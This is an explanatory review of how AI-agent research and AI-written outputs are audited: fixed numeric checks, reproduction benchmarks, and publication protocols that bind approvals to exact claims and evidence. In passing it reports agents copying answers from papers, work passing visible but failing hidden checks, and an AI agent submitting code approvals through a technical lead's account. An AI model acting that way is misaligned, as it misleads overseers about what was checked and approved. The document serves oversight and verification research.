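On this test, adding strict fixed checks to Codex caught no additional problems and blocked two sound projects. One of these gave a confidence interval of 0.9965 to 0.9985, which the agent had correctly calculated from 25 errors in 10,000 tests but had not written to a log. The other described a result as "1.4598 percentage points below" another, while the log recorded −1.4598. The program treated the missing minus sign as a mismatch because it did not account for the word "below".

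The fixed checks also missed semantic errors. In one project, a script divided by the size of the whole dataset instead of the size of a segment. Every wrong result was in the log, so the number check passed. Claude Sonnet missed this error every time.

Sixteen projects are too few for precise error rates. Codex caught all seven defective projects, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 65%. The team also wrote the answer key and, after an internal audit, changed the label of the project with the confidence interval, which had originally counted as defective. Under the original label, Codex caught seven of eight.

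The team then locked the number and code checks and tried them on 21 new scenarios, 18 of which led to a completed report. All 18 reports were sound, so the test could measure false alarms but not missed faults. The code checks raised no false alarms. The number check wrongly flagged 2 of 289 numbers, or 0.69%. At that rate, a paper with 100 numbers would have a 50% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

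Yang and colleagues therefore recommend blocking a project only when the code checks fail, and passing doubtful numbers to the AI model as leads. This seems right unless a project requires its agent to log every number it derives. The fixed checks take milliseconds and have no model fees, while every model audit uses paid computing. In one part of the study, the team's Codex quota ran out after 5 of 48 planned audits. Producing the new reports with Claude Haiku cost 32 cents in total.

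The checks that need few resources are also useful for papers by others. In three of seven showcase papers from a system called AI-Researcher, they found a total of 25 table entries that the logs didn't support.

### How well AI agents reproduce studies

ReAgent and FabScore both rely on agents that can get someone else's code to run, which agents can now do well if the files are complete. In one of the best results of 2026, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues report in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* that Claude Code got 93.4% of 221 tasks right, compared with 62.1% for Codex. The tasks came from 54 papers, and Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. That is about what one would expect, since a paper had four tasks on average and 0.934⁴ is 76%.

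The researchers chose tasks that a person could already reproduce, except for ten that were impossible because data or code were missing. Claude Code correctly identified all ten when it had only the data and code. When it also had the published paper, its accuracy on those ten fell to 63.3% because it tended to copy the answer from the paper. It therefore makes sense to withhold the reported result from a checking agent until it has produced its own.

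Agents do worse on less carefully prepared material. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims from 20 papers. The study attributes 60% of the failures to data problems and 11% to agent mistakes. A failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence against a paper until someone finds out why it failed.

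Machine-learning papers are harder to reproduce, partly because agents may have to train a model or write missing code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents one result to reproduce from each of 100 recent papers. The best agent succeeded with 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, and 27% of those without trained models. When there was no code, which makes the task closer to replication, the best rate was 15%. None of the four agents used the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the drop in success when files were missing is more informative than the rates.

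*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best configuration earned 59% of the available marks but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks. The agents often built plausible models and ran simulations, but were weakest at validating the results.

*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT to assist them, and some let it lead the work with minimal guidance. The first two groups reproduced results equally often, and both did substantially better than the AI-led teams. The teams without AI also found significantly more major errors than either of the other groups.

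*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) appeared in *PNAS* in May, but the experiment's first results date from early 2025 at the latest, and models have improved greatly since. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reproducing a number and spotting an error are separate skills than that people still do either better than AI.

### After a successful rerun

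A successful rerun can't show that the experiment was well designed. If test data leaked into the training data, or an agent chose the best of 20 methods by test score, the rerun will reproduce the inflated result.

A sound experiment can also be too small to answer its question. *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a system of agents that tests medical hypotheses using scans and keeps the plan, code and statistics from every step. It gives the example of a comparison with 13 patients and a statistical power of 0.38, so if the smallest effect worth detecting were real, the study would miss it 62% of the time. A rerun would again find no significant effect, but that would be almost no evidence about whether an effect exists.

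VERITAS has a fixed rule that a non-significant result counts as evidence against the hypothesis only if the study's statistical power is at least 0.8. Otherwise, it labels the study "underpowered". This prevents an agent from presenting the absence of evidence as a negative finding, but someone still has to decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter.

A rerun also can't show that a result holds elsewhere. One RECLAIM task is to reproduce an accuracy of 79.42% for a method of adapting an image-recognition model. The test uses one version of the model and a single collection of satellite images, EuroSAT, so reproducing the figure doesn't show whether the method works on medical scans or street photographs. RECLAIM deliberately picks the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting a paper's main claim, so an agent that gets 79.42% has confirmed that experiment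 but not the paper's larger ones.

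## Publication protocols that tie a verdict to its evidence

A correct verdict can end up attached to a claim that nobody checked. Suppose a paper reports that a method classified 79.42% of EuroSAT's satellite images correctly in a single run. A checker repeats the experiment and gets the same figure, and an editor approves the sentence. Someone then shortens it to "79.42% accurate on satellite images", and the web page leaves out the note about the single run. The data, the log and the approval are genuine, but they apply to the original sentence.

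*Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent epistemic promotion", because the claim now looks better supported than its records justify. VeriLoop guards against it in research reports by blocking late rewording. Several other protocols from 2026 apply the same idea to publications, experiments and software changes.

### Builds, attestations and public logs

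These protocols build on older tools from software security, such as reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Volunteers did something similar with the export of Alpöge's Riemann archive.

Signed attestations cover the steps between source code and finished product. A project using the tool in-toto lists the steps, such as compiling and testing, and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of its input and output files. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for such records.

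Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), an internet standard, adds a public log. Its operator registers signed statements in the order they arrive and gives each sender a receipt. The log is append-only, so if anyone secretly changed an old entry, it would no longer match the receipts that other people hold.

| Tool | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | This program came from this source code | Whether the source code is any good |
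| Signed attestation | A named party recorded this step on these files | Whether the step was the right one, or done well |
| Append-only log | Someone registered this statement, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the statement is true |

A laboratory could test a method on three examples, sign an accurate record of the test and register it. Every signature and receipt would be valid, but somebody would still have to decide whether three examples are enough. Tiltack and colleagues point out that SCITT leaves such questions to its users by design, and *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) concludes that signing and logging alone don't make a claim valid.

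The strength of signed evidence also depends on who signs it. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for commerce between AI agents, puts an agent's own report, such as "Issue resolved, no breaking changes", in the weakest of its six classes of evidence. The agent's signature shows only that the report came from that agent. A signed receipt from an outside service with no stake in the result is stronger evidence.

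### Six obligations and one permit

Tiltack and colleagues' Publication-Accountability Calculus is a set of rules for the moment of publication. It computes a hash from the claim's exact wording together with its evidence links, required runs, policy and intended presentation. Shortening the sentence changes the hash, so the rules treat the result as a new candidate that has to meet six obligations for itself:

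| Obligation | What it requires | Why the shortened claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Links from this wording to every required piece of evidence | The links lead from the old sentence |
| Runs | A record of each required run, with its target and hashes of its output | The record names the old version as its target |
| Measurement | A supported statement of what people measured and what they did not | Nothing covers satellite images outside EuroSAT |
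| Approval | A decision by an authorised person about this exact version | The editor approved the old sentence |
| Presentation | A page that shows the claim, its limits and its status as recorded | The page omits the note about the single run |
| History | A signed sequence of events, with a plan for later challenges and corrections | The plan refers to the old version |

The files from the original run may still be useful, but new records have to link them to the new wording.

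Each obligation has three possible results. A pass comes with a "witness", the evidence that the obligation holds for this version. A fail comes with a counterexample, here the mismatch between the approved sentence and the current one. "Cannot verify" identifies the check that nobody could settle, for instance because the record of how the two versions are related is missing. Both a fail and a "cannot verify" block publication, but a fail requires the editor to look at the new sentence, while "cannot verify" requires someone to find the missing record. ReAgent's "blocked" outcome serves the same purpose in audits of research code.

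A paper can meet the measurement obligation by admitting that something was not tested, as long as the records support the admission. For example, the paper could state that nobody tested the method on other satellite images. A pass would then mean only that the paper disclosed the gap.

Success on one obligation can't make up for failure on another. Averaging the scores would be dangerous because a claim that fully met five obligations and completely failed a sixth would score 83%. It would clear an 80% threshold even if the failure was that nobody had approved the claim.

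When all six obligations pass together, the system can issue a permit for one publication. Publishing uses up the permit and creates a permanent record. If the connection fails and the publisher tries again, the system returns the same record instead of publishing twice. The relevant times must also come in this order:

evidence cutoff ≤ human decision ≤ signature on the decision ≤ check < end of the permitted period,

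and the check must finish by the time the permitted period starts. Suppose the evidence closes on Monday, the editor approves and signs on Tuesday, the system checks everything on Wednesday, and the permitted period runs from Thursday for a week. The original sentence appears on Thursday. If someone replaces it on Friday and wants to restore it word for word on Saturday, the used permit doesn't come back. Saturday's check would also fall after the permitted period began, so the editor would have to approve the same sentence again. This seems stricter than necessary, and Tiltack and colleagues describe it as a restriction of this particular set of rules.

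### What the tests covered

The team tested the rules with a model checker, a program that checks every state a small model of a system can reach. It explored 110,764 states in ten models and found no violation. Six of the models, with 80,376 of those states, came unchanged from an earlier version and don't test the newest timing rules. Those rules fix a mistake in the previous version, which could accept a proof of approval dated before the approval itself.

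The team also set up 76 deliberately unsafe configurations. Each produced either the expected violation or, in a model of what different observers can see, a blind spot that the team had declared. The protocol would therefore not catch all 76.

In another test, the team ran three working programs in four combinations on 240 cases and scored 183 of them. All 183 matched the expected result, with 75 acceptances and 108 rejections. Earlier changes to the cases and programs make this perfect score less impressive. Two trial runs had produced 192 scored cases and nine discrepancies, and the team withdrew some types of case before the final test. AI-assisted changes had also brought all three programs closer to the expected answers. Tiltack and colleagues disclose all this and claim only that the programs are consistent with one another.

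Verdicts can mislead even when they agree. In one unscored case, all four combinations returned a pass, but the specification was unclear about how to link a measurement to its evidence, so their agreement couldn't show what the rule meant.

Nobody has yet built and tested an independent version from the specification alone, run a field trial, or measured how often stale approvals cause trouble in real publishing. The team tested permit software that follows an older version of the rules. That software keeps its records in memory, so it is unknown whether the single-use rule would hold after a crash or if two servers acted at once. An outside test is more important because Tiltack coordinates projects that use the protocol and expects to join a company that has implemented it.

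### ClaimReceipt, Proof-or-Stop and LEDGER

A reported result can also mislead when some runs are missing. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) addresses this problem in experiments on AI agents. Before the experiment starts, the operator signs a list of all planned runs. The system checks whether anyone can recompute a reported number from the saved records, and whether those records cover every planned run. Each claim then gets a verdict of pass, invalid or inconclusive.

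In a trial with 30 simulated purchases, Zhu and Chang removed the last receipt. The other 29 still formed a valid signed chain, so a check for tampering would have found nothing wrong. ClaimReceipt compared them with the list of all 30 purchases and marked the coverage inconclusive. When the researchers withheld the buyers' private data instead, the coverage check still passed, but the claims about profits and savings became inconclusive.

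Zhu and Chang also ran the system on 1,392 older records, where it reproduced all five verdicts from their manual audit. In one case, a safeguard for buyers seemed to help by 37.6 points on average, but the 95% interval ran from −34.2 to 109.3, so the verdict was inconclusive. The five matches are weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because a program that always gave the same answer to each type of question could have matched them too. The system also gave the expected result on 11 planted faults and raised no false alarms on eight harmless changes. It is more worrying that an AI model that tried to predict the 11 results from the written specification got only three right, because a standard is of little use if outsiders can't tell what it requires. However, this was an exploratory test of one model.

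*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to the status labels on a coding agent's work, such as "tested" and "ready to merge". When an agent reports that its code is tested, the label changes only if there is fresh evidence for the current state of the source code. The "proof" in the name means evidence that satisfies such a rule, not proof that the program is correct.

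Huang and colleagues planted faults in coding tasks and counted how often the process amplified work that passed the visible checks but failed hidden ones. This happened in 31 of 1,800 cases without the rules and in 2 of 1,800 with them. A process with an added reviewer but no enforced review still had 14 cases, so making the review compulsory seems to matter, beyond having a reviewer. The rules lowered the rate by only 1.6 percentage points, though, and the study covers 24 tasks and one family of models. The researchers describe the implementation as open-source, but they write on their GitHub page, *Proof or Stop* (2026), that they are still preparing the code for release.

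In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) leave the verdict to a person. Their software records an agent's session and draws a graph that links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. Someone who doubts a figure in a report can follow the links back to the table it came from and the command that produced the table. The underlying records come from a fixed procedure, but an AI agent chooses the links, so a link labelled "supports" may be wrong. The software therefore keeps the original records one click away and logs how the agent built the graph.

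| System | What it governs | What happens when evidence is missing | How its makers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication-Accountability Calculus | Publication of one exact version | "Cannot verify" blocks publication | Finite models and in-house test cases |
| ClaimReceipt | Reported results of agent experiments | The affected claims become inconclusive | 1,392 old records, 30 new ones, planted faults |
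| Proof-or-Stop | Status labels in a coding agent's work | The label doesn't change | Planted faults in 24 tasks, and its own development |
| LEDGER | A person's review of an agent's session | The reviewer decides | Two case studies, on data analysis and coding |

Some systems have no category for unsettled claims. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes one that rejects a claim if it can't retrieve the cited source. This is a safe rule for deciding what to include in a report, but a reader might take "rejected" to mean "false". Sutherland's record of the Riemann checks avoided that confusion by listing two kernels as having declined the proof.

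### Outputs that come with a proof

The strictest variant requires a formal proof for every answer. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, call this "proof-carrying output" and demonstrate it on tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendation systems. It works like this:

1. An authority publishes a rule precise enough for a program to decide whether an answer complies.
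2. The AI returns an answer with a proof that it follows from signed inputs under the rule.
3. Independent software checks the proof.
4. Before acting on the answer, the user commits the question, rule, answer, proof, time and version of the checking software to an append-only log.
5. The user reveals the proof only if there is an audit.

The commitment fixes the contents without disclosing them, so nobody can invent a better justification after something has gone wrong.

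Under a hypothetical tax of 20% on income above 10,000, a proof can show that the tax on a signed income statement of 50,000 is 8,000. If the taxpayer really earned 70,000, the proof is still valid, but the correct tax is 12,000. Avni and colleagues explicitly leave out whether the inputs are genuine and whether the published rule is correct. They also exclude free-form prose, which rules out most of what a research paper says.

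Mathematics suits this approach much better. Bowers and Ludäscher pressed Claude for more than the short certificate it had given that 474,397,531 is prime. Claude then produced a Lean project containing the certificate, the theory of why such certificates work, and a proof for this number, so a sceptic no longer has to rely on Claude's explanation of the theory.

### A perfect record of a mistaken approval

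These protocols can preserve a wrong verdict along with its evidence. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tests the checker in Lightcap, a system that publishes AI-written answers. Lightcap ties each approval to the exact answer, so nobody can reuse it for another. The test used 900 answers that people had already compared with their source documents. Of these answers, 302 contained at least one unsupported passage.

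| Method | Unsupported answers accepted | Supported answers accepted | Unsupported share of published answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcap's checker | 291 of 302 (96.4%) | 95.2% | 33.8% |
| A simpler check with the same AI model | 41 of 302 (13.6%) | 66.9% | 9.3% |
| Publish everything | 302 of 302 (100%) | 100% | 33.6% |

Lightcap's checker accepted unsupported answers at a slightly higher rate than supported ones, so using it was no better than publishing everything. Even if this checker's approval were signed, logged and exactly bound, it would be almost no evidence that an answer is supported.

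The simpler check asked only whether the documents supported every factual statement. Lightcap's check also asked whether the answer met the request and covered the topic, among other things. The two checks differed in format as well, so the comparison can't show whether the questions or the format made the difference. The simpler check rejected a third of the good answers. All the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones would probably do better. Within that range, though, size barely helped. The smallest model accepted 301 of the 302.

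Alpay and Alpay also found a gap in the binding. An approval covered the answer, the request and the requirements for the answer, but not the version of the evidence. They took 65 approved answers and changed only the evidence's fingerprint, as would happen if someone corrected or withdrew a source. All 65 still passed the publication check. After the researchers added the fingerprint to the check, all 65 failed.

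Tiltack and colleagues cite this study and accept its main point, that exact binding can't make an unsupported decision correct. They don't claim that their protocol establishes truth, and an authorised person can use it to approve a false statement. *Assay* (2026), a system that marks claims as stale when the code changes, has the same limit. Its gate requires fresh, signed and independently reviewed evidence but doesn't guarantee that the evidence is sufficient.

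Like Lean's stored proofs, a record is still useful after a mistake. If Lightcap keeps each answer with the documents it relied on, someone can run a better checker over the old approvals and look for the 291. But someone has to suspect the original checker first, and a complete, tidy record may make that less likely.

### Cost and adoption

ClaimReceipt added only 0.021% to the time the AI model took and 9.9 kilobytes of data per transaction, or about 10 gigabytes for a million transactions. Privacy can be a bigger problem, because recomputing a buyer's savings requires the buyer's private preferences. ClaimReceipt encrypts these for an auditor, but in the trial one operator held all the keys.

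The larger cost is in withheld work and repeated approvals. In another of Alpay and Alpay's experiments, an AI revised 28 of 65 approved answers. A strict rule that blocks every changed answer would publish only 37. Falling back to the approved version publishes all 65, and it also gave the best results of the three policies that did so:

| Policy for revised answers | Published answers that didn't match the reference |
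|---|---|
| Publish the revision under the old approval | 36.9% |
| Recheck the revision, and fall back if it fails | 27.7% |
| Always fall back to the approved version | 18.5% |

Rechecking did worse than falling back because the checker approved bad revisions. In a later round, for example, it approved changing the sculptor from Bernini, the right answer, to Canova. The difference between the two policies could be due to chance, and some mismatches were only differences in wording. Still, keeping the approved version is an easy way to meet the objection that strict binding leaves readers with nothing.

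Some analysis can also remain valid after a paper is edited. Tiltack and colleagues worked out when authors can change which claims a paper includes without redoing a particular statistical test. In their example, three claims have evidence scores of 8, 1 and 8, where a false claim would score at most 1 on average. Any selection that includes the first claim keeps the expected share of false claims to at most half, but selecting only the second claim does not. The new selection still needs new approval.

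Adoption of these protocols has barely begun. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes one company's coding-agent system, which stopped when the code had changed instead of reusing an old approval and old test results, but calls its own evidence limited. Manji (2026) shows in *Who Approved This?* how such rules can fail. At a financial startup, the only approval for 71 of 263 code changes was one that an AI agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. A valid signature or login shows only which account gave an approval, so Manji recommends separately recording who made the decision.

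Checks can also become less effective after a company adopts them. *Bounded Loops* (2026) warns that a check may keep running after changes in the code have left it with nothing to test. People complain when a check wrongly blocks good work but don't notice when it lets everything through. Assay partly guards against this by refusing a change if fewer tests ran than before, unless a person has approved the drop.

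There is some demand for better evidence. Most reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) already set extra conditions before they look at AI-written code. About 42% require evidence that a known person will maintain it, and 65% postpone changes with vague AI-written descriptions. These habits show that reviewers want someone to be answerable for the code, but not that they would accept a formal protocol.

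Organisations may not need a new publication protocol. Tiltack and colleagues built a rival publication system from an ordinary database, a policy-enforcement tool and in-toto. It gave the wrong result in 8 of 21 tests, for instance by accepting a different run from the one required. After the team added explicit rules for the three kinds of fault, the system passed every test it had failed. The team wrote both the tests and the repairs, so other faults may remain, but an organisation that already uses in-toto could add these rules without replacing its tools.
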